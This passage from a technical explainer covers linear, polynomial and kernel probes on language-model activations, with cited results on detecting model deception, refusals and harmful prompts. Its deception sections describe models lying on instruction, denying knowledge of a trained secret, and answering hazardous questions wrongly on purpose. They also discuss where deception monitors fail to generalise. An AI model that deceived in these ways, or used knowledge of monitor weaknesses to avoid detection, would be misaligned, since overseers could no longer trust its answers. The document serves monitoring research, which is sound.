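With the full amount of nuisance, PCA did no better than random directions because, as in the two-coordinate example but in more dimensions, the components with the most variance mostly described the nuisance. The size of the drop depends on the variances Lee and Kondor gave the nuisance, so it doesn't predict what would happen with a real pair of models. The result does show that PCA can lose nearly all of a signal that a linear fit to all the coordinates still finds.

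The span of the five probes withstood the nuisance, but it lost every concept the probes did not cover, even without the nuisance. Lee and Kondor found a milder loss in real models. They built a subspace from probes for eight concepts, including toxicity and sentiment, and used it to transfer probes from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 3-billion-parameter one. The toxicity probe had an AUROC of 0.959 whether they used the subspace or all the coordinates. A probe for privacy violations, which were not among the eight concepts, reached 0.681 with the subspace and 0.952 with all the coordinates.

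Lee and Kondor consider this failure useful because it shows when a transferred probe has no support from the concepts used to build the subspace. But the failure is also a reason to prefer a method that doesn't depend on labels if the goal is to compress activations once and fit probes for new states later.

### How many components real probes have needed

In the deception study on the Gemma 3 models, Kumar varied only k, the number of principal components to which the last-token activation was reduced. Kumar then fitted a logistic regression with a ridge penalty to those components, using 60% of the 2,000 answers for training. The table gives the AUROC for each model size, and the last row shows the penalised linear probe on all the coordinates.

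| Components kept | 1B (d = 1,152) | 4B (d = 2,560) | 12B (d = 3,840) | 27B (d = 5,376) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| All coordinates | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A probe on 20 components reaches an AUROC of at least 0.984 on every model. It fits 21 coefficients to the labels, while a probe on the full activations fits between 1,153 and 5,377, depending on the model. Larger models do not consistently need more components. The largest model has the highest score with 5 components, and the 12B model has the lowest with 20 and with 50. The probes in this study mainly detect the instruction to lie, so detecting a subtler state could take more components.

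Kazei needed even fewer components to tell refusals from wrong answers. Two gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 73.2% for always predicting "wrong". His main probes keep 16, but he repeated the analysis with 4, 8, 32, 48 and 64 components and reports that the results are not specific to 16. Here refusals and wrong answers differ largely along high-variance directions, at least late in the network. A plot of the first two components shows refusals and other answers thoroughly mixed at layer 14, but by layer 28 the refusals form a separate cluster.

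Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, used the activations of Llama-3-8B to distinguish human-written text from text written by language models. On Wikipedia articles, the first two components separated the two groups by layer 6. For their detector, they kept 100 of the 4,096 components in each layer, fitted one probe per layer and averaged the scores. With 1,500 training texts per dataset, the detector achieved AUROCs between 0.896 and 1.000 across 16 datasets.

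Quaremba and colleagues' probes performed nearly identically with and without PCA. One likely reason is that the probes also had a ridge penalty, which already suppresses low-variance directions, though gradually instead of removing them entirely. PCA made more practical difference in a second version of the detector, a single probe that takes activations from all the layers as input. With 32 layers, PCA shortens that input from 131,072 numbers to 3,200.

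Quaremba and colleagues also tested probes trained with few labels, where compression should help most. The probes came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 labelled texts. They still fitted PCA to the full training set, which is legitimate because PCA needs no labels and unlabelled text is usually plentiful. But the curves without PCA were again almost the same, so PCA did not appear to reduce the number of labels needed in this experiment.

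In Kumar's study, too, the compressed probes come close to the full linear probe but don't clearly beat it. In these studies, PCA yields a probe with far fewer fitted coefficients and little or no loss in performance, provided k is large enough. Cross-validation can be used to choose k without using the test set.

### Does failure with one component mean many dimensions?

Kumar goes further and rejects the hypothesis that a single direction represents deception. Kumar concludes that the signal has several dimensions because one component reaches only 0.609 to 0.804 in the sweep, while five or more reach over 0.9.

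The failure at k = 1 doesn't refute the single-direction hypothesis. Kumar defines this hypothesis as the existence of a vector w for which the probability of deception is σ(w·h + b), where σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. A logistic regression on all the coordinates has exactly this form, and in Kumar's results it scored between 0.998 and 1.000, so one direction is enough to separate the two classes almost perfectly. The failure at k = 1 shows only that this direction is not the one along which the activations vary most.

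The probes with k = 5 or k = 20 are also single directions, because a linear probe on principal components is equivalent to one set of weights on the original coordinates. Increasing k lets the fit choose from more directions, but the score is still a position along one line. In the two-coordinate example, AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.998 when the second component is added, even though the label is one-dimensional by construction.

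Kumar also found that probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another. This is better evidence that no single direction covers every kind, but the sweep over k did not test this sort of transfer between datasets.

A second test in the same study has a different problem. Kumar applied PCA to the differences between deceptive and honest activations and checked whether any component was larger than chance would produce. To simulate chance, Kumar reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences in each of 1,000 runs. No component exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulated values in any of the four models. Kumar took this to mean that the probes combine many weak features that do not form a coherent subspace.

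The test could hardly have come out differently. If δᵢ is the i-th difference, PCA without centring depends only on the matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢδᵢᵀ,

and reversing the sign of δᵢ leaves δᵢδᵢᵀ unchanged. The simulated data then have exactly the same components as the real data. If the analysis centres the differences first, the real data are at a disadvantage. Centring removes whatever the differences have in common, while differences with random signs average out to nearly zero and so lose almost nothing. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, which is the clearest single direction possible, centring would leave no variance at all and the test would find nothing. Kumar reports the size of the first real component relative to the simulated 95th percentile for two of the models, and the ratios run from 0.798 to 1.000, as this argument would predict.

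### Several directions for one label

The same label can also have more than one good direction. In Kazei's data, the direction from the average refusal to the average wrong answer lies almost entirely in the plane of the first two components. Logistic regression finds a direction that does not, at an angle of 63° to the first. The wrong answers vary widely along roughly the same line that connects the averages, and logistic regression can give that line less weight because it accounts for this spread.

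In the two-coordinate case with 100 examples per class, the average topic of the two classes will typically differ by about 1.4 by chance, compared with a real gap of 2 in the label coordinate. A probe that points from one class average to the other therefore gives the topic considerable weight, and its AUROC is only about 0.58. Logistic regression on the same 200 examples would come close to 0.998. Matched pairs reduce the problem by giving both classes the same topics.

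Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, compared the two kinds of direction more systematically. They reduced activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to 64 components and fitted probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones. On questions from Reddit, the direction between the class averages had nearly the same AUROC as trained classifiers, which reached 0.80 to 0.85. But the two kinds of direction were about 60° apart (a cosine of about 0.5). The probes also ranked the questions differently, and typically only about 40% of the questions in one probe's most rhetorical 20% were also in the other's.

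Yao and colleagues conclude that several directions represent rhetorical questions, each emphasising different cues. The content of the questions that different probes rank highest is better evidence for this than the difference in rankings alone. Their probes trained on different datasets favoured different material, in some cases questions that took a stance within a long argument and in others questions that stood out by their syntax. Different rankings alone would not establish the conclusion, because two probes can disagree about which positive examples score highest even when both detect the same signal. Suppose the true signal lies along one direction, the noise is equal in all directions, and the best probe has an AUROC of 0.998. A probe at 45° to the signal still reaches 0.977. Two such probes on opposite sides of the signal are at right angles to each other, so their noise is unrelated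 and their rankings can differ.

One way to look for further directions is to remove the first and try again. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, did this for deception in six Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model to argue for a right or a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and labelled arguments for wrong answers as deceptive. They fitted a linear probe w to the activation at the last token and subtracted the part of every activation that lies along w,

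h → h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

After this step, every activation scores zero on w·h, so the same probe can no longer tell them apart. Boxo and colleagues then fitted a new probe to what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until accuracy fell to chance, a method called iterative nullspace projection. They report about 20 directions related to deception in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

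These numbers are compatible with Kumar's near-perfect result with a single direction. One direction can be enough to detect a state even if the rest of the activations contain enough related information to detect it without that direction. The experiment shows that some linearly readable information lies outside the first probe's direction, so deleting that direction would not make the label unreadable.

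The counts are harder to interpret as a number of separate signals, because a count in the tens could come from one signal that the probes locate imprecisely. A probe fitted to limited data never points exactly along the signal, so removing its direction leaves part of the signal behind. If the angle between the probe and the signal is θ, a fraction sin θ of the gap between the classes remains. For example, a signal might lie along a single direction and start with an AUROC of 0.998, with equal noise in all directions. If each new probe is 45° away from what is left of the signal, the best remaining direction still has an AUROC of 0.60 after seven rounds. If each is 70° away, reaching 0.60 takes 39 rounds.

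The number of directions found also depends on how well the first probe works, because a strong signal takes more rounds to remove than a weak one. In Boxo and colleagues' study, probes on models below 3 billion parameters started at under 70% accuracy and fell quickly, while probes on larger models started higher and took more rounds to fall. At least part of the apparent growth in the number of directions may reflect that deception was easier to detect in the larger models from the start.

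## Adding squares, products and other nonlinear features

Once PCA has reduced each activation to k numbers, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them. Some labels require more than a weighted sum, and the simplest example is a label for whether two properties agree.

Suppose each example has two coordinates, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, and is positive when they are equal. The positive points are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For any linear score s = w₁a + w₂b + c, the two positive scores add up to 2c, and so do the two negative scores, so no threshold can have both positives above it and both negatives below it. If the four points are equally common, every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because changing the sign of both coordinates reverses the ranking but keeps the labels the same. The product ab is 1 for both positive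 points and −1 for both negative points, so a probe with this one extra feature can classify all four correctly.

Lee and Kondor hid two such coordinates in a 64-dimensional space with a random affine map (a linear map plus a shift). A linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and a probe with all squares and products had 1.000. They also tested harder versions, in which 2N points lie around a circle with alternating labels. Equality is the case N = 2. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while polynomials of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on new points. More data would not have helped the lower-degree polynomials, because a polynomial of degree n changes sign at most 2n times around a circle, and fitting 2N alternating labels requires 2N sign changes.

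Real labels are rarely this extreme. A linear boundary can always get three of the four corner points right, so it does well if the fourth is rare. Lee and Kondor gave a probe two scores, one for how risky a prompt was and one for whether the model refused it. The label was positive if the model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A linear probe on the two scores had an AUROC of 0.906, and adding their product raised it to 0.976. The linear probe's AUROC is high for a label of this form, possibly because one kind of positive was much rarer than the other. If nine in ten positives were harmful compliance, and both scores were perfect, the difference "risk minus refusal" would have an AUROC of 0.9.

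### Why compression comes first

A full quadratic probe on k coordinates has a constant, k ordinary weights, and a weight for each of the k(k + 1)/2 squares and products:

1 + k + k(k + 1)/2.

That makes 153 coefficients at k = 16, 2,145 at k = 64 and 8,394,753 at k = 4,096. Cubic terms raise the count at k = 64 to 47,905. The earlier rule for random labels also applies, with the number of features in place of the number of coordinates. A quadratic probe on 16 components can fit half of all possible labellings of 306 examples, and one on 64 components can do the same for 4,290. A penalty on the weights reduces this flexibility, but a probe on 4,096 uncompressed coordinates trained on 1,000 examples would still have about 8,400 coefficients per example.

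Compressing activations before computing products can discard directions used in those products. Suppose the task is to detect whether a and b have the same sign, where a is ±3 and b is ±⅓, and PCA keeps a but drops b. No function of a can do better than chance, because a alone is unrelated to whether the signs agree. A linear probe usually loses only some accuracy when it loses one of several directions that each carry part of a linear signal, but a product can't be computed without both factors. The nuisance test described earlier showed how easily high-variance directions can displace the ones that matter.

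Comparing a linear probe's scores at different values of k would not reveal this loss, because the linear probe is at chance with or without b. So although Kumar found that 20 components are enough for a linear deception probe, a quadratic probe may need a different number.

Choosing the directions with a linear classifier fitted to the label fails for a similar reason. In the equality example, the best linear weights are zero, so the fitted direction is just noise. One alternative is to fit linear probes for the features the label depends on, here the sign of a and the sign of b, and multiply their scores. This requires a good guess about what those features are, and labels for them.

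### Why polynomials

Lee and Kondor give a theoretical reason to prefer squares and products over other nonlinear features a probe could use. Their argument relies on the fact that a model's internal coordinates are partly arbitrary.

Their argument starts with two models that give identical scores to every possible next token on every input. Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be their final activations on input x, with the same length d, and let U₁ and U₂ be the matrices that turn these activations into token scores. Identical scores mean that U₁h₁(x) = U₂h₂(x). If the columns of U₂ are linearly independent, we can solve for the second activation:

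h₂(x) = (U₂ᵀU₂)⁻¹U₂ᵀU₁ h₁(x).

One model's final activations are thus a fixed linear function of the other's, possibly plus a shift if the token scores include added constants. Lee and Kondor show that the linear map is invertible under mild conditions. They also prove that nearly equal scores imply nearly linear alignment, as long as U₂ is not close to losing rank.

They conclude that the choice of probe family should not depend on which of these coordinate systems we have. For every probe in the family that uses one system, the family should contain a probe that gives the same scores using the other. They also require the family to have a finite number of coefficients and to contain every weighted sum of two of its probes. Apart from the trivial family, whose only probe scores every input zero, the only continuous families that meet all three conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed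 degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and full quadratic probes are degree 2.

One-dimensional examples show why quadratics work and the alternatives fail. Replacing x with x + 1 turns x² into x² + 2x + 1, which is still a quadratic. Shifting max(0, x), the function inside many neural networks, moves its kink, and no finite list of such functions can produce kinks everywhere. Rescaling the input of eˣ gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

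Keeping the products and dropping the squares fails for the same reason. If we rotate the four points of the equality example by 45°, they move to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), where the product of the coordinates is always zero. The information is now in the difference of the squares. PCA could return either set of coordinates, because a and b have the same variance.

In a larger test, Lee and Kondor fitted quadratic probes to a numerical target in 64 dimensions and then changed the coordinates at random 20 times. They could convert the full quadratic to each new system with errors of about 10⁻¹¹. In the new coordinates, a probe restricted to 50 chosen squares and products was far less accurate than always predicting the average. The test kept the same 50 terms throughout, and choosing new terms after each change might lose less accuracy.

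Lee and Kondor prove the affine relation only for the final layer, so their theorem does not show that only polynomial probes are legitimate at other layers. Most probes read middle layers, where two models with identical outputs might differ in more complicated ways. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that these layers may have other symmetries, which could allow other kinds of probe.

The theorem also depends heavily on the requirement about sums. A neural network with ten hidden units has a finite number of coefficients and still has ten hidden units after any affine change of coordinates. The theorem excludes such networks only because the sum of two of them may need twenty units. It is not obvious why a probe family should have to be closed under addition.

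The theorem covers the expansion but not the PCA compression before it. Rescaling one coordinate can change which directions PCA keeps, so the full method still depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Low-rank products

A quadratic probe doesn't need a separate coefficient for every pair of coordinates. It can instead learn two linear scores and multiply them:

s(z) = α(v₁·z + b₁)(v₂·z + b₂) + w·z + c.

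With 64 coordinates, each of the two factors has 65 coefficients, the linear part has another 65, and α brings the total to 196, compared with 2,145 for the full quadratic. The number of products is called the rank, and increasing it makes the probe more flexible. An affine change of coordinates turns a product of two linear scores into another such product, so the rank limit does not depend on the choice of axes. But the sum of two rank-one probes generally has rank two, so Lee and Kondor's preferred quadratic probe does not meet their own requirement about sums. They justify it instead by its stability under changes of coordinates.

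They tested it on subject–verb agreement in three small open Pythia models. They fitted 30 linear probes to single tokens from English sentences with grammatical annotations. For each subject–verb pair, they computed all 30 scores for each word and used the resulting 60 numbers to predict whether the two agreed. They also predicted a harder label, which was positive when either the subject and verb agreed or the verb was in the past tense, but not both. The table gives the AUROC.

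| Model | Label | Linear | Full quadratic | One product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Agreement | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | Agreement | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | Agreement | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Pythia 70M | Agreement or past tense, not both | 0.635 | 0.684 | 0.798 |
| Pythia 160M | Agreement or past tense, not both | 0.612 | 0.689 | 0.800 |
| Pythia 410M | Agreement or past tense, not both | 0.614 | 0.672 | 0.803 |

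On plain agreement, one product improved on the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic can represent everything the single product can, but it did worse in every row because it overfitted. On 60 scores, it has 1,891 coefficients, compared with 184 for the single product. Its training AUROC was at least 0.995, and the gap between training and test was 5 to 11 times as large as the single product's.

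Probes on the raw activations of both tokens did even worse, scoring 20 to 32 points below the single product. Compressing the activations to scores that were already relevant therefore helped a great deal. However, the 184 coefficients exclude those of the 30 token probes, and training those probes also required labels.

To prevent the probe from recognising sentences, Lee and Kondor always took the subject and the verb from different sentences. The language model never processed the two words together, so it cannot have represented whether they agreed. It represented whether each word was singular or plural, and the probe did the comparison. This is fine for a monitor that needs to know whether two conditions hold together. But when a probe is used as evidence of an internal state, advocates of simple probes worry about exactly this, that the probe works out the answer itself from simpler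 information in the activations.

### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use polynomials of higher degree, but arrange them so that most inputs need only the linear part. Their truncated polynomial classifier has the score

s(z) = c + w·z + Σᵣ λᵣ⁽²⁾(uᵣ⁽²⁾·z)² + Σᵣ λᵣ⁽³⁾(uᵣ⁽³⁾·z)³ + …,

where r runs from 1 to the rank R in each sum. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each later term projects the activation onto R learned directions, raises the results to a power and adds them up with weights. Products of different coordinates are included in this form, since

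ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

A product of two linear scores can therefore require two of these squares, so rank one is more restrictive here than in Lee and Kondor's probe. Oldfield and colleagues found that rank-one versions did not reliably beat linear probes. They recommend a rank of at least about 32 and use 64.

They train the terms one at a time. First they fit the linear probe by logistic regression and freeze its weights. Then they add the quadratic term and train only its weights, so that the total score predicts the labels as well as possible. They freeze those weights and repeat the process for each higher term, up to degree 5. Stopping after any term leaves a working classifier. When they instead trained the whole polynomial at once, the versions cut off at a lower degree were unreliable.

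This lets the classifier stop early. The user picks a threshold τ between 0 and 0.5. After each term, the classifier converts the running score to a probability and stops if the probability is below τ or above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.2, a linear score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, so the classifier stops. A linear score of 0.4 corresponds to 0.60, which is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the classifier computes the quadratic term. If this adds 1.5, the probability rises to 0.87 and the classifier stops.

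These probes are much larger than linear probes. With activations of length D, each added degree requires R(D + 1) parameters, where R is the rank. For Gemma 3 27B, where D = 5,376, that is 344,128 parameters per added degree at rank 64. The degree-5 probe has 1,381,889 parameters in all, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe. Each added term is as large as 64 linear probes, so the average compute doubles if just one input in 64 goes on to the quadratic term and none goes further. Oldfield and colleagues report that stopping early often matches the full polynomial while using only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe, which is possible only if very few inputs go beyond the first term.

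The task was to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to fool safety filters. Oldfield and colleagues averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, tried two layers per model, and kept the one that did better on a validation set drawn from the training prompts. The table gives F1 on the test set as a percentage. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags). The quadratic probe uses a low-rank sum of squares, and the neural network has about as many coefficients as the polynomial.

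| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The degree-5 polynomial probe beats the linear probe on all four models, but by only 0.04 to 1.35 points. With 1,700 test prompts, an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparing the probes on the same prompts removes some of that noise. The five training runs behind each figure don't reduce it, because they share a test set. On Gemma and Llama, the quadratic probe does about as well as the degree-5 probe, so the higher degrees add little there.

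The gain from nonlinearity also depends on the layer. Oldfield and colleagues separately tested six layers of the Llama model, and both probes had their best validation scores at layer 12, which the main comparison did not use. At that layer, the linear probe scored 84.62 on the test set and the polynomial probe 84.78, so the gain shrank from 1.24 points to 0.16. The linear probe at layer 12 also scored slightly higher than the polynomial probe in the table, which has hundreds of thousands more coefficients.

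The gain also varied by kind of harm. On Gemma, the full polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts that asked for private information about individuals and on those about social stereotypes. The polynomial also did better on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, its F1 was 57.66, compared with 46.27 for the linear probe, and it flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, while the linear probe flagged 12.5%.

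But both probes used a fixed probability threshold of 0.5, so some of this difference may come from where each probe's scores fell relative to it on the new data. An AUROC would have shown whether the polynomial also ranked the prompts better.

Oldfield and colleagues trained on roughly 69,000 prompts, after setting aside a fifth of the data for validation, but their polynomial still has about 20 coefficients per training example. They say they did not test small datasets, which they expect would need stronger regularisation. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the higher-order terms would help at all with only a few hundred labels. Applying the same form after PCA would require far fewer coefficients. On 16 components, a rank-4 quadratic term adds only 68.

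The quadratic term can be split exactly into contributions from pairs of coordinates, which is an advantage over a neural network. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, Gemma's classifier gave a score of 18.11 after the quadratic term. The pairs that Oldfield and colleagues identify as raising the score most each added about 0.005. With 14 million pairs, the exact breakdown may still be hard to read, and they concede that the combinations have no obvious meaning to a person.

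### Do quadratic probes help with varied kinds of lie?

Harmful prompts are a fairly uniform target with plentiful labels. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested quadratic probes on deception, where the training and test data contained different kinds of lie. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The test data came from four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models:

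- the model follows an instruction to convince the user that it is, for instance, human
- the model denies knowing the user's gender, after training to keep it secret
- the model gives an answer it believes to be wrong to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject
- the model denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task.

The table gives AUROCs for a linear probe, then a quadratic one. The Mistral activations come from 20% and 66% of the way through the network. The Gemma activations come from about two-thirds of the way through, and the table lists results for the raw activations first, then for their sparse autoencoder features.

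| Test | Mistral, 20% | Mistral, 66% | Gemma activations | Gemma autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed identity | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| Secret gender | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.56 / 0.38 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.43 |
| Hazardous question | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.52 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.54 | 0.31 / 0.48 |

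On Mistral, the quadratic probe did worse than the linear probe on average, at 0.42 compared with 0.47. On Gemma it did better, at 0.54 compared with 0.49, but the whole gain comes from the last row. Without that row, both probes average about 0.55. In the last row, the linear probe scored near 0.3, ranking lies below honest answers more often than not. The quadratic probe scored near 0.5, which is less misleading but still roughly chance. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise.

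The quadratic probe was probably also at a disadvantage because Moustafa and colleagues trained on single-token activations but tested on activations averaged over the whole response. Averaging is harmless for a linear probe but not for squares and products. If a coordinate is +1 on one token and −1 on the next, its square is 1 on both tokens, but the square of its average is 0. The quadratic features therefore had systematically different values in testing than in training.

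Another result suggests that the shape of the boundary was not the main problem, because a linear probe separated the classes fairly well when it was trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and recorded the activation at the final token. They trained a logistic regression on half of each test set and scored it on the other half. For Mistral, this probe had AUROCs between 0.75 and 1.00, even on the sets where the other probes were at or below chance. The comparison is indirect because this probe used different activations from the probes in the table.

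The kind of lie in the training data affected the results, although Moustafa and colleagues examined this only with the linear probe. At the earlier depth in Mistral, training on exaggerations worked best for claimed identity, fabrications for the hazardous questions and omissions for denied knowledge. Leaving out DolusChat worked best for the secret gender. At the later depth the order changed, and training on all three kinds together was not the best choice in any test. A quadratic probe can fit a curved boundary between its training examples, but those examples don't determine where a new kind of lie will fall.

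### Kernel methods

A kernel method avoids choosing a list of features in advance. It scores a new activation by its similarity to each training example:

s(h) = α₁K(h₁, h) + … + αₙK(hₙ, h),

where K is large for activations that are close together. The fit chooses one coefficient αᵢ per training example. The boundary can take almost any shape, so without a penalty such a probe can usually memorise its training labels exactly.

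Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a version called a Recursive Feature Machine, which also learns which directions should count towards similarity. Its kernel is

K(h, h′) = exp(−√((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) / L),

where L sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance, and M is a d × d matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. At first M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. After fitting the coefficients, the method computes the gradient of the score at each training example, which shows the directions in which a small change would affect the score most. It then replaces M with the average of the gradients' outer products,

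M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇s(hᵢ)∇s(hᵢ)ᵀ,

and fits the coefficients again. A few rounds of this concentrate the kernel on the directions that affect the prediction.

In the equality example, this method can find the directions a and b, which a linear classifier cannot. If the first fit has learned the score ab, its gradient in the (a, b) plane is (b, a). The outer product of this gradient with itself, averaged over the four points, is the identity matrix in that plane and zero in every other direction. The next round therefore uses only a and b. Projecting the activations onto the top few eigenvectors of M also reduces their dimension, much as PCA does, but with directions chosen for their effect on the label.

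On Llama 3.1 8B, Beaglehole and colleagues compared this kernel method with linear and logistic regression on several hallucination datasets, using the best single layer for each. On HaluEval's question-answering data, the kernel method was the least accurate, at 91.6% compared with 92.0% and 92.8%. Its lead was largest when they applied directions learned on that data to HaluEval's general questions, where it reached 82.0%, compared with 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. On the other two datasets, it beat the better linear method by 1.3 and 1.6 points, but results there varied by three to six points between random splits.

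Beaglehole and colleagues' highest scores mostly come from combining all layers. They project each layer's activations onto its learned directions, join the results into one list, and fit a second predictor to it. With all layers combined, the kernel method reached 93.8% on the question-answering data and logistic regression reached 93.5%. Much of the advantage over a single-layer linear probe on this data comes from using more layers, which a linear method can also do.

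A Recursive Feature Machine is a low-parameter probe only in a loose sense. To score a new activation, it needs the training activations, their coefficients and the matrix M, which has 16.8 million entries when d = 4,096. Keeping only a few eigenvectors of M and fitting a small probe to the projections would remove most of these stored values, but the labels would still have influenced which eigenvectors were chosen.

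### Sparse autoencoder features

A pretrained sparse autoencoder provides a nonlinear expansion of the activation, learned without the probe's labels. Each of its features responds to one direction in the activation and is zero below a threshold. Features of this kind can replace a product. In the equality example, max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 at the point (1, 1) and 0 at the other three, and max(0, −a − b − 1) does the same for (−1, −1). Their sum separates the classes perfectly. Whether an autoencoder contains features like these depends on its training text, since it wasn't trained to detect this label.

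The autoencoder that Moustafa and colleagues used on Gemma 2 27B has 131,072 features, so even a linear probe on all of them has 131,073 coefficients. Across the four kinds of lie, the linear probe averaged 0.48 on the autoencoder features and 0.50 on the original activations. Oldfield and colleagues had suggested using polynomials of autoencoder features to make the interactions easier to interpret. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests, the quadratic probe averaged 0.52 on the autoencoder features and 0.56 on the original activations, so combining the two expansions did not improve detection over the quadratic expansion alone. They tested only one layer, and the training data differed so much from the test data that there was little signal for better features to bring out.

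## Fitting the probe with a penalty on its weights

The last step is to choose a weight for each feature, whether the features are raw coordinates, principal components, or squares and products. Without a penalty, the fit matches the training labels as closely as it can, including any chance patterns. A penalty discourages large weights, so a probe with thousands of weights can behave like one with only a few.

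### Ridge regression

Let X be the table of training features, with one example per row, and y the column of labels, +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Subtracting the average from every column of X and from y takes care of the constant, which carries no penalty. Ridge regression then finds the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, so the solution is

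w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With 200 examples and 4,096 coordinates, XᵀX has no inverse, but adding any positive λ to its diagonal makes it invertible. The equivalent formula w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y requires inverting only a 200 × 200 matrix. Setting λ to zero gives the earlier formula for a probe that reproduces coin-toss labels.

The λ here is for an objective that sums the squared errors. If the objective averages them, as in the recipe at the start, the same fit needs λ/n. Comparing values of λ across studies therefore requires knowing which convention each study uses.

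### Why unpenalised logistic weights diverge

Ridge-penalised logistic regression replaces the squared error with the logistic loss and minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

If λ is positive and both classes are present, the penalized loss has a single minimum. This minimum has no closed form, but standard software can find it.

With λ = 0, the loss may have no minimum. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. With b = 0, the average loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.007 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10. A larger weight always gives a lower loss, so the weight grows until the fitting software stops. The same happens whenever a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, because scaling up the weights moves every score further in the correct direction. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the best weight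 in this example is 1.63, and with λ = 0.01 it is 3.36.

Perfect separation is common with activations. Gao and colleagues checked 28 layers on each of six datasets and found a boundary with no training errors in 152 of 168 cases. They treat this count as a rough diagnostic because some fits stopped before converging.

### When squared error is enough

Squared error treats a yes-or-no label as a number, so it penalizes scores that are too far on the correct side. A positive example with a score of 3 has an error of (1 − 3)² = 4, the same as a positive example with a score of −1, which the probe gets wrong. The logistic losses for these two examples are 0.05 and 1.31. Examples far on the correct side can therefore misplace a least-squares boundary, but they barely affect a logistic one.

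If the activations in each class are roughly normal with the same covariance, this matters little, because both methods approach the same direction as the amount of data grows. Squared error is then adequate for any purpose that depends only on the ranking of the examples, such as computing AUROC or setting a threshold to flag 1% of held-out negatives. Tuning λ with squared error also takes little compute, because one singular value decomposition of X provides the solution for every λ (*Ridge Regularization*, 2020).

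Some uses of a probe need probabilities. If missing a deceptive answer is 20 times as bad as reviewing an honest one, the probe should flag any answer with a probability of deception above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The early-stopping classifier of Oldfield and colleagues also uses probabilities to decide when to stop. A least-squares score s estimates 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a positive label, but s can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, so a score of 1.6 would correspond to an impossible probability of 1.3.

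The probabilities from logistic regression may not be calibrated. If they are, about 80% of the examples given a probability of 0.8 are positive. In the one-feature example, a penalty of λ = 0.1 gives the positive examples a probability of only 0.84, though all of them are positive. If the penalty is too weak, the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, even for new examples that the probe gets wrong. A common remedy is to fit two more coefficients, a and c, on held-out examples and report 1/(1 + exp(−(as + c))), where s is the probe's score. This also works for least-squares scores, and it leaves the ranking of examples unchanged as long as a is positive.

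### How ridge shrinks each direction

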